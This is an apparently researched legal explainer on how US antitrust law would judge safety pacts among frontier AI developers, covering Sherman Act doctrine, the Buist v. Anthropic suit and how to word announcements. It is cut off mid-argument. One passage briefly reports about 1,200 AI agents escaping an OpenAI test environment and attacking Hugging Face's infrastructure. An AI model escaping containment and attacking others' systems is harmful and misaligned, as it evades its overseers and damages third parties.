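# Designing an AI safety agreement between competing developers that antitrust law does not condemn outright

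## What antitrust law asks about an agreement between competitors

An AI safety agreement is any understanding between competing developers about how they will test, build, release or hold back their systems for the sake of safety. Developers here are the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Some modest agreements exist. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this exercise as a starting point for deeper cooperation. Under more ambitious proposals, developers would jointly slow or stop training new models.

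US antitrust law protects competition between firms, so courts treat agreements between rivals with particular suspicion. Lawyers call these horizontal agreements because the firms compete at the same level of a market. Courts condemn some horizontal agreements without hearing any reason for them, and weigh others at length. The treatment depends largely on the agreement's content and structure, so its drafters have some control over it.

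On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Appeals from that court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which has its own versions of some antitrust tests.

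### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) makes illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade among the states or with foreign nations. Read literally, that would outlaw ordinary business, because a firm that promises its next thousand chips to one buyer has restrained its trade with all the others. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. The Court's decision in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, uses the word "undue" with the same meaning.

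A plaintiff under section 1 must prove that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. The restraint must also affect interstate or foreign commerce, which defendants in a national industry rarely dispute.

The agreement need not be written or binding. Courts can infer one from what firms say and do, but parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. A developer that delays a model purely on its own judgment falls outside section 1, whatever its size. Section 2 of the Act covers monopolisation by a single firm, and courts apply it more cautiously. In *Rule or Reason?*, the law professors Carrier and Lemley (2025) give the practical reason that a company has to do business but can always avoid agreeing with its rivals.

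Most of the difficulty lies in the word "unreasonable". Courts have developed three ways of deciding what it covers.

### The per se rule

Under the per se rule, courts presume that a few kinds of agreement are unreasonable and allow no rebuttal. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or agree to restrict output lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement. They may not argue that the price was fair, that their market share was too small to matter, or that the industry was in trouble. The Supreme Court explained in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that the presumption comes from experience. After enough cases of one kind, judges can predict with confidence that a full inquiry would condemn the agreement, so they stop holding one.

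Reliance on experience also limits the per se rule. Carrier and Lemley write that courts have narrowed it "to the vanishing point" over four decades. No new per se category has appeared for many decades, and judges often decline to apply an old category to conduct in a slightly new form or a new industry, even where the conduct fits quite easily. Carrier and Lemley think judges are too cautious here. A safety agreement between AI developers is new in both form and industry, which helps its defenders, though less if the agreement limits what the developers make or sell. Courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions per se, as Felstead notes, with exceptions for arrangements judges have little experience with and for industries whose product could not exist without some restraint.

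### The quick look

The second approach is a shortened inquiry for agreements that are obviously harmful but do not fit the per se rule. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which someone with a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that the arrangement would hurt customers and markets. The plaintiff can then skip the expensive work of defining a market and measuring the defendants' power in it. The defendants lose if they cannot offer a plausible benefit to competition. If they can, the court moves on to the full inquiry.

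Two cases show when a quick look is enough. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan under which the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs US college sport, limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court declined to apply the per se rule because college sport cannot exist unless teams agree on some rules, but it condemned the plan without requiring proof of market power. *California Dental* concerned a dentists' association that restricted advertising. The Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit had been wrong to use a quick look, because the restrictions might plausibly protect patients from misleading claims. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 2009) recounts that the Ninth Circuit then made a fuller inquiry and found for the dentists.

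Courts do not often use the quick look. Leslie argues in *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) that *Alston* turned it from a tool for condemning obviously harmful agreements into one that defendants can also use to have restraints approved without a trial.

### The rule of reason

Courts judge all other restraints under the rule of reason, examining how each one affects competition in its market. In the classic statement of the rule, *Board of Trade of Chicago v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the facts of the business and the restraint's history, purpose and effects. Modern courts have divided that open-ended inquiry into steps, with the burden of proof passing between the parties. The Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and used them again in *Alston*.

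At the first step, the plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect. Carrier explains that the plaintiff can do this with direct evidence of harm, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or by proving that the defendants have market power, which requires defining the market and showing their strength in it. The plaintiffs in *American Express* failed at this step. The card company forbade merchants to steer customers towards cheaper cards, and the Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown harm across the whole card market, which included cardholders as well as merchants.

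If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive rationale, meaning a reason based on improving competition or what buyers get from the market. Carrier and Lemley stress that a worthwhile social purpose is not enough, which clearly matters for safety agreements. If the defendants meet this burden, the plaintiff can still win at the third step by showing that they could reasonably achieve the same benefit with less harm to competition.

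The courts in *Alston* went through all three steps. The NCAA did not dispute that it controlled the market for the athletes' services and could hold their compensation down. It argued that amateurism preserved consumer demand for college sport by keeping it distinct from professional sport. The trial court accepted that argument for some of the limits. But it found the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary", and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld its order against them. The Court added that defendants need not prove that they chose the least restrictive means available. The alternative in *Alston* was significantly less restrictive, and a marginal difference would not have justified the order.

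The Supreme Court has not decided what happens when a restraint does real harm but also brings a real benefit that no milder measure would achieve, and the appeals courts disagree. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the trial court must then balance the harms against the benefits as a fourth step, though it admitted that its earlier decisions were inconsistent on this point. Other circuits balance without the third step, and some have adopted the Supreme Court's three steps with no balancing. Carrier and Lemley argue for all four steps. For developers in California, a court may therefore still balance harms against benefits even if their agreement has a good justification and no milder alternative exists.

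### Naked and ancillary restraints

To decide whether a limit on competition belongs under the per se rule or the rule of reason, courts often consider whether it serves a wider lawful cooperation between the parties. A naked restraint serves no such cooperation. An ancillary restraint is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint activity, so courts judge it under the rule of reason even if the same promise would be illegal per se on its own. The distinction goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel*, an 1898 appeals court decision.

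In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), usually called *BMI*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to a price agreement between competitors. Thousands of composers had licensed their songs through two organisations, each of which sold broadcasters a blanket licence to its whole catalogue at one price. CBS called this price fixing, and in a literal sense it was, since competing composers no longer set their own prices for that licence. But the blanket licence was a new product that no single composer could offer, and nobody could sell it without a common price, so the Court treated the price agreement as part of making the product available.

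In the closely related case *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had merged their refining and petrol-selling businesses in the western United States into a joint venture, which then charged one price for both brands. Station owners sued for per se price fixing and lost. The Court reasoned that the venture was a single firm setting the price of its own goods, so the ancillary-restraint test did not apply. This reasoning protects the core business of a genuine, lawful joint venture, but not companies that continue to compete and merely call their arrangement a venture.

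The Ninth Circuit's leading statement of the test is *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare Services* (2021). AMN and Aya both supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. AMN had more requests than its own nurses could fill, so it passed some of the work to Aya, on condition that Aya did not solicit AMN's employees. When the relationship broke down, Aya attacked that condition as a naked restraint between rival employers. The court asked two things:

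- whether the restraint was subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction;
- whether it was reasonably necessary to achieve that transaction's procompetitive purpose.

The court answered yes to both questions. The companies were really cooperating to supply nurses to hospitals, and AMN could more readily give work to a rival that was not poaching its staff. The court then applied the rule of reason, and Aya lost at the first step because it lacked evidence of harm in a relevant market.

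The same questions apply to AI. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models, and each promises not to use what it learns in its own products. These promises limit competition a little, but they serve a separate activity, the testing, and neither developer would open its models without them. A bare promise not to train a larger model is harder to classify, because a court would first have to find a joint activity that the promise serves.

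### What classification changes

Under the per se rule, the defendants' reasons are irrelevant to liability, and individuals risk prison. Violations of section 1 are felonies, with maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a company and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can impose larger fines based on the gain or loss that the offence caused. In practice, the Justice Department prosecutes under section 1 only for conduct within the per se categories, so an agreement judged under the rule of reason carries mainly civil risk.

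The rule of reason also changes the odds in civil cases. Carrier has counted how federal courts disposed of rule-of-reason cases since 1977, when the Supreme Court began moving many restraints out of the per se category. His second survey covered February 1999 to May 2009. He read 738 antitrust decisions on Westlaw that mentioned the rule of reason and found 222 in which a court had reached a final determination under it. Defendants won 221 of them. The exception was *United States v. Visa U.S.A.* (2003), in which the Second Circuit struck down rules that stopped banks in the Visa and MasterCard networks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The table compares that survey with the earlier one and a later update. The step-one figures for the first and last periods are calculated by subtraction from published totals.

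| Period | Final rulings | No anticompetitive effect shown (step one) | Court balanced harms and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 418 (84%) | 20 (4%) |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 215 (97%) | 5 (2%) |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | 176 (98%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| All | 897 | 809 (90%) | 26 (3%) |

These numbers are a poor guide to how a suit against AI developers would end. Nearly all the cases in the 1999–2009 survey ended on a motion to dismiss or on summary judgment, before any trial. Carrier left out unreported jury verdicts and rulings that let a case proceed, so the count omits plaintiffs who survived those motions and then settled for large sums. The cases also cover restraints of every kind, including a hospital's training requirements for surgeons and an airline's discounts to travel agents. Many plaintiffs failed because the defendants lacked market power or because nobody had shown that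 they had it. A plaintiff would probably find the first step easier against an agreement among most of the leading AI developers, particularly if the agreement openly delays a product.

Escaping the per se rule, then, lets the parties defend their agreement on its merits, but a court may still find it unlawful. The NCAA avoided the per se rule in both *Board of Regents* and *Alston* and lost both cases.

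### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case. The Justice Department can bring civil suits and is the only one of the four that can prosecute. The Federal Trade Commission can bring only civil cases, under a separate statute that prohibits "unfair methods of competition," including whatever section 1 prohibits. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or enforce their states' own antitrust laws. Private parties can also sue, and Felstead cites the Commission's observation that they bring most antitrust cases. Because states and private parties can sue, a friendly federal administration removes only part of the risk.

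Private plaintiffs face hurdles unrelated to the merits. Since *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), only direct purchasers have been able to recover damages for overcharges under federal law. This includes someone who pays a developer for a chatbot subscription, but generally not someone who pays a software company that builds on the developer's model. Several states, including California, allow indirect purchasers to sue under state law. Arbitration clauses in customer contracts keep other buyers out of court, and the Supreme Court has made class actions harder to bring.

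Plaintiffs who win can recover three times the loss they prove (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The multiplier is the same under the per se rule and the rule of reason.

Liability is also joint, so the plaintiff may collect the whole judgment from any one party to an unlawful agreement, however small that party's role. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays has no right to contribution, so it cannot make the other conspirators pay a share. If three developers cause a loss of $200 million, the judgment is trebled to $600 million. If two of them settle early for $20 million each, courts subtract those payments after trebling, and the third owes $560 million. This gives every defendant a strong reason to settle before the others, even if it has a reasonable defence, and makes joining a safety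 agreement riskier for a small developer than its market share would suggest.

### Kinds of safety agreement

A court can infer little about the parties' promises from the word "safety" in an agreement's title. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists several forms of cooperation, including joint testing, incident sharing, common standards and pauses that begin when a model crosses a danger threshold. Under such a pause, a developer whose model fails a safety test would notify its competitors, and all of them would halt work on that type of model until adequate safeguards were in place. Developers could also agree to cap computing power or to pause development until a fixed date. One agreement may combine several of these promises.

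| Kind of agreement | What the parties promise |
|---|---|
| Joint testing | To run agreed safety tests together, or on each other's models |
| Incident sharing | To tell each other about safety failures and near misses |
| Safety standard | To meet a published requirement, such as passing a given test before release |
| Capability-triggered halt | To stop developing or releasing models that reach a set level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold) until safeguards are in place |
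| Compute limit | To train models with no more than an agreed amount of computing power |
| Timed pause | To stop training or releasing specified models until an agreed date |

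## Decide what can be done without an agreement

A developer can do much of what these promises describe without promising anything to a rival. It can test its own models, publish the level of dangerous ability at which it will stop, and hold back a model that reaches it. Drafters should first settle how much of a safety plan each developer can carry out as its own policy, because that part needs no defence under section 1.

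Two events in 2026 show what a single company can do on its own. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering joint slowdowns. In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever other developers did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks. Holland & Knight notes that this arrangement requires no coordination between competitors.

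However, a developer that stops alone may lose its place to competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to suspend training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

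### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competitors often act alike without agreeing to. Two petrol stations on the same corner watch each other's signs and change their prices within the hour. The Supreme Court called this conscious parallelism in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993) and said it is not in itself unlawful. A developer may likewise read that a rival has paused, decide that it can now pause without falling behind, and do so. An agreement also requires what the Court called in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

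In *Twombly*, telephone and internet subscribers claimed that the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence was mainly that none of the companies had tried to enter another's territory. One chief executive had also told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court noted that he had also doubted such a business could last. It concluded that each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and agreed with the trial judge that the case should be dismissed.

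Plaintiffs usually try to fill this gap with "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. These include private contact shortly beforehand, an abrupt change of practice, and conduct that would hurt a firm if its rivals did not do the same. The Ninth Circuit applies them strictly. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), it upheld the dismissal of a claim that guitar makers had agreed on minimum advertised prices, although they had adopted similar policies over a few years and attended the same trade association's meetings. Each maker could have decided separately to give in to pressure from Guitar Center because the retailer was too large to risk offending.

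Conduct against a firm's own interest is the difficult factor for AI developers, because they have explained why none of them would slow down alone. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. If the developers later slow down together, a plaintiff can quote such statements as evidence that they would not have done so separately. A developer that has its own reason to slow down is much better placed to rebut that claim. OpenAI's summer pause, for example, followed an attack by its own agents, and any company might stop work after that, whatever its rivals were doing.

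### Invitations to collude

If one firm proposes a cartel and its rival refuses, they have made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. The Federal Trade Commission can still act under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, because it interprets that ban as covering the invitation.

One of the Commission's cases concerned an invitation made in public. Valassis Communications was one of two US publishers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. On a call with stock analysts in 2004, Valassis said that it would stop competing for its rival's customers and raise its prices, but would return to a price war if the rival did not do the same. The Commission alleged in 2006 that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to give that much detail, and Valassis settled.

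Nearly all the Commission's invitation cases have settled, so courts have had little chance to review the theory. Because private plaintiffs cannot sue under section 5, an unaccepted invitation exposes a developer to an order from the Commission but not to treble damages. The developer faces a greater danger if the rival then behaves as the invitation proposed, because a plaintiff can use the invitation to prove an agreement under section 1.

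### Conditional promises to pause

Anthropic's June essay made a conditional promise of this kind. The company wrote that, if systems existed to verify what its rivals were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead reads this as a market leader announcing that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors halt theirs.

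The resemblance to Valassis is uncomfortable because Anthropic spoke in public, only a handful of companies could respond, and it made its own restraint depend on theirs. But Anthropic gave no date, duration or list of models, and it spoke of what it "expected" to do under a verification system that nobody has built. According to the essay itself, a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A rival that accepted would not have known what it was agreeing to. The governments and researchers who would have to build the verification system were also an obvious audience. The statement was therefore probably not yet an offer.

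Anthropic's statement would come closer to an offer as Anthropic filled in the missing terms. In contract law, a statement is an offer if the person addressed can conclude the bargain just by assenting. Antitrust courts care less about form, since they can infer assent from conduct, but they still need a plan definite enough for someone to join. Suppose Anthropic announced that it would suspend training runs above a stated size from 1 March if two named rivals did the same, with a named auditor checking all three. Either rival could accept by suspending those runs on 1 March, even if it never replied.

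Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause more credible but also establish the existence and terms of an agreement.

### Separate contracts with one auditor

Developers could try to avoid dealing with one another by each signing a contract with the same independent auditor. Felstead discusses a version of this proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which the auditor runs safety tests and triggers pauses when one developer's model fails. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct pact, but points out that one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output.

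Courts describe such arrangements as a wheel. The auditor would be the hub and its contracts the spokes, and the plaintiff must prove a rim, meaning an understanding among the developers. The Supreme Court found such an understanding in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) without evidence that the competitors had spoken to each other. The manager of two Texas cinema chains had written to eight film distributors, demanding that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for the distributors' better films and stop showing those films in double bills. The letter named all eight addressees, so each knew that the others had received the same demand. Each risked losing business if it complied alone. They largely complied, and the Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without agreeing on it beforehand.

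*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) is closer still to a conditional pause. The retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling their popular products to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales, and several went along only after the retailer assured them that their rivals would too. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the Commission's finding that the makers had agreed with one another through the retailer. In *Musical Instruments*, by contrast, the guitar makers each dealt separately with Guitar Center, with no agreement among themselves.

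The terms of an auditor's contracts therefore matter more than their number. A contract that makes a developer stop when its own model fails, whether or not anyone else has signed, gives a court little basis for finding an agreement among the developers. The risk rises sharply if the contract takes effect only when three rivals have signed, or if it makes one developer stop because another has failed a test. An auditor that tells each client what the others intend to do creates the same problem, however carefully the contracts are worded.

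### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, brings many of these questions before one court. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide. They say the alleged slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less than they would be under free competition. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

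The plaintiffs had no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They relied on press reports and on what executives and employees had said in public:

- In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort.
- On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, including common limits for developers in democratic countries. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations.
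- On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement in public.
- On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
- On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. Stan quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use the remarks about a waiver to show that the companies understood the antitrust risk and went ahead. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal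 agreement* (2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

These facts give the plaintiffs more than the subscribers in *Twombly* had. The Ninth Circuit said in *Kendall v. Visa* (2008) that a complaint should specify who did what, with whom, where and when. The *Buist* plaintiffs can give these details for the public statements, including exact dates. Amodei openly called for coordination, so the plaintiffs don't have to infer that aim from a pattern of behaviour. Lehane's remark is also evidence of private contact between three of the defendants. Public statements can support a finding of agreement. In *Petroleum Products* (1990), the Ninth Circuit let a case against oil companies go to trial partly because their public announcements about prices seemed to serve little purpose except coordination.

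The alleged acceptance is weaker. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post of 12 September, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The first statement is an opinion about the industry and makes no promise about OpenAI's own speed. The second is a commitment, but admitting evaluators does not by itself delay any product. The weeks of work that Lehane described could have concerned testing or incident reports, and his account did not include SpaceXAI. Amodei's request for a waiver could also be evidence against an agreement, since a person who thinks that coordination needs permission has arguably not begun to coordinate.

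Harm may be harder still to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, although they say the coordination began to form months earlier. To recover damages, they will have to show what better service they would have received and what it was worth. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so the early filing hurts that claim less. The complaint gives a judge good reason to believe that the companies talked about pacing, but much less reason to believe that they promised it. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, the outcome is likely to depend on what the three companies discussed in those weeks.

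None of the four companies commented in the first days after the filing, and the reported dispute since then has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from the others' and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). Separation would probably have suited SpaceXAI, because the evidence of private contact concerns the other three defendants.

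SpaceXAI had already struggled to enforce Grok's terms of service in the same district. In August, a judge in San Jose declined to move a privacy case to Texas because Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given the user clear enough notice of the terms, according to PPC Land's *xai loses texas venue bid*. On 22 October, another judge refused for a similar reason to send a subscriber's complaint about automatic renewals to arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Each ruling depended on what one user saw when he signed up.

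A claim that stays out of arbitration can still fail in court. *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid, 2026) reports that, in a case about OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing, a California federal judge kept ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft in court but dismissed the antitrust claim.

### Public pledges in Texas v. BlackRock

Courts have already considered whether joining a public cause can amount to an agreement to cut output. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, asset managers that hold large stakes in competing US coal producers. The states alleged that the three had joined climate initiatives whose members made public commitments on emissions, then used their shareholder votes and meetings with management to press the coal companies to produce less. The asset managers denied any agreement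 and said each had kept its own discretion. In August 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a few state-law claims and let the rest proceed, including the Sherman Act claim.

The judge decided only that the states' account was plausible, and his ruling does not bind courts in California. It still matters to developers because it let a case proceed in which public pledges with a worthy aim were a large part of the alleged agreement. Unlike the *Buist* plaintiffs, the states could point to the asset managers' formal membership of organisations with written commitments, and to years of later conduct that seemed to carry those commitments out. The AI developers had signed no common pledge on pace when the subscribers sued. If they sign one and their release dates then slip, their position will look more like that of the asset managers. It would be worse in one respect, because the developers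 make the product whose output is in question, while the asset managers only held shares in the producers.

### Wording announcements and keeping records

A developer that wants its safety policy to count as unilateral should give its own reasons for the policy and not make it conditional on what rivals do. The hypothetical announcements below are ordered from least to most antitrust risk.

| Announcement | Probable reading |
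|---|---|
| "We will not release a model that fails our published cyber test." | The developer's own policy |
| "We ask Congress to require this test of every developer." | A request to government, which antitrust law generally protects |
| "We agree with our competitor that the industry must slow down." | An opinion, but useful to a plaintiff if both companies then slow down |
| "We would pause if other leading developers verifiably did so." | A conditional promise, too vague to accept as it stands |
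| "We will stop large training runs on 1 March if our two main rivals do." | An invitation to collude, and probably an agreement if they stop |

Replies need as much care as first announcements. Altman's promise to "do the same" on evaluators was harmless in substance, but it gave the plaintiffs a phrase that sounded like acceptance. He could have announced the measure as OpenAI's own decision, given OpenAI's reasons, and not mentioned Anthropic.

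A developer's internal records should show that its stated reasons for pausing were the real ones. The most useful document is a dated memorandum, written before the developer learns of a rival's plans, that sets out the test results or incident behind the decision and names the people who made it. The memorandum should also record what the developer will do if its competitors do not slow down. If it will pause anyway, the memorandum is strong evidence of an independent decision. A developer that meets its rivals to discuss safety should also keep the agendas and notes, because without them a plaintiff will ask the court to infer what they discussed.

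None of this helps a company that will really stop only if the others do. Its files will show that, and plaintiffs can obtain them once a case survives a motion to dismiss. Such a company needs an agreement and a justification for it that a court will accept.

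## Choose a justification that a court will hear

The reason developers most often give for slowing down together is that each fears losing customers if it is careful alone, so each spends too little time on safety. Felstead calls this a race to the bottom. The description may well be accurate, but it makes a bad defence under section 1 because it treats competition itself as the source of the danger. The Supreme Court has rejected versions of that argument.

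### The engineers' safety argument

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted an ethical rule that its members "shall not solicit or submit engineering proposals on the basis of competitive bidding", according to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025). The rule prevented clients from comparing prices before they had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge had to pick its engineer before discussing the fee.

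The government sued in 1972. The Society conceded that the rule limited competition but defended it on grounds of safety. It argued that engineers who had to compete on price would submit deceptively low bids and then do inferior work, endangering the public. It added that cheap engineering could cost more overall, because an engineer who saves effort on a design may specify more expensive construction. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, points out that the safety argument closely resembles the case for AI developers to stop racing. In both, competition leads to too little investment in safety and the public bears the risk.

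The courts never decided whether the engineers were right about the danger. The trial judge considered findings on that question unnecessary, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It held that a court applying the rule of reason must decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. By passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already decided that competition generally gives buyers better goods and services, including safer ones. The Court therefore called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

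NSPE describes the decision as a per se ruling. In 1986, however, the Supreme Court cited it as an example of its own reluctance to condemn professional rules per se. The Court's reading is worse for developers because, if the engineers' argument failed even under the rule of reason, developers who escape the per se rule would get a full hearing but still could not use that argument.

### Dentists and trial lawyers

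The dental group in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) forbade its members to send X-rays with insurance claims. Insurers asked for X-rays so that they could limit payment to the cheapest adequate treatment, and the dentists wanted to stop them from second-guessing their decisions. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in the Anderson area of Indiana. It argued that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, so an insurer relying on one might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed.

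The Court applied the rule of reason and unanimously found the agreement unlawful. It treated the Federation's defence as a repeat of the engineers' argument, since both assumed that customers who got what they asked for would make unwise or even dangerous choices. The Federation also had no evidence that insurers' decisions had harmed any patient. The Court quoted the phrase "the name of the game is money" from a 1974 presentation by one of the Federation's later founders.

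Like the dentists, developers who agree not to release a model would withhold something their customers want. At best, *Indiana Federation* is a precedent for hearing their case under the rule of reason. But the Court easily condemned the dentists' agreement under that rule, without requiring proof that it had raised prices.

The lawyers in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had a more attractive cause. About 100 private lawyers regularly represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983, about 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Two weeks later the city council raised the rate to $35. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the city would not have raised them without the boycott, and that the increase had improved representation.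 It still found the boycott illegal per se, as a naked restraint on price and output.

Developers could distinguish this case because the lawyers wanted higher pay, while the parties to a safety agreement may not want to raise any price. The Court did give weight to the lawyers' aim, contrasting them with civil-rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants and sought no special advantage for themselves. But it also approved the lower court's reasoning that competitors can fix prices by cutting supply, since scarcity raises prices. Good motives would not help developers if their agreement raised prices in this way and they profited from it.

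### What the Court left open for professions

The opening for a safety justification comes from footnote 17 of *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). In that case, as O'Keefe recounts, the Supreme Court condemned a minimum fee schedule for lawyers as price fixing and refused to exempt the professions from antitrust law. But the Court said in the footnote that treating professions exactly like other businesses would be unrealistic. Their "public service aspect," among other features, might require a court to judge a practice differently than it would elsewhere.

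In *Professional Engineers*, the Court limited the footnote. Professions had no broad exemption, though some ethical rules might regulate and promote competition. The Society's rule was too sweeping to qualify because it applied to simple as well as complicated projects, and to sophisticated as well as inexperienced clients. The Court noted that the Society could still ask the trial judge to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

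*California Dental*, the 1999 decision that required a fuller inquiry into a dental association's advertising rules, gives the best account of what a profession may argue. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of dental work even after they have paid for it. A filling may fail because the dentist did a poor job or, in the Court's example, because the patient bit a tough walnut. Misleading advertisements do more damage in such a market, so restricting them might help patients choose. The Court accepted this possibility even though the dentists had a financial interest in the rules. Four of the nine justices dissented.

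The engineers and the Indiana dentists had kept useful information from their customers, whereas the California dentists claimed to be keeping out bad information. A rule that helps buyers compare products gives them more of what competition is supposed to provide, so defendants can justify it without attacking competition.

Lower courts have shown similar caution about medical ethics rules. The American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors to use methods of healing with a scientific basis and not to associate professionally with anyone who did otherwise. It included chiropractors in that group, and they sued, alleging a conspiracy to eliminate their profession. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the AMA's stated concern for patients raised "questions of sufficient delicacy and novelty at least to escape per se treatment". *Koefoot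 v. American College of Surgeons* (1986) concerned a rule against surgeons leaving their patients' after-care to doctors who were not surgeons. The trial court applied the rule of reason to ethical rules that, on their face, set standards of care without reference to the professionals' economic interests.

The AMA escaped the per se rule but still lost. To defend its conduct at a second trial, it had to prove, among other things, that it could not have addressed its concern for scientific care in a less restrictive way. The judge ruled against it in 1987, and the appeals court upheld her decision in 1990, noting that the AMA had not shown that it had tried to educate the public or that it lacked the means to do so.

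### O'Keefe's argument

O'Keefe asks whether AI engineers could use this opening. He imagines them agreeing, through the ethical code of a new or existing professional body, not to build unsafe AI. He deliberately leaves "unsafe" undefined. Drawing on a summary of the cases by the law professors Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, he argues that such a rule could earn rule-of-reason review if it meets three conditions:

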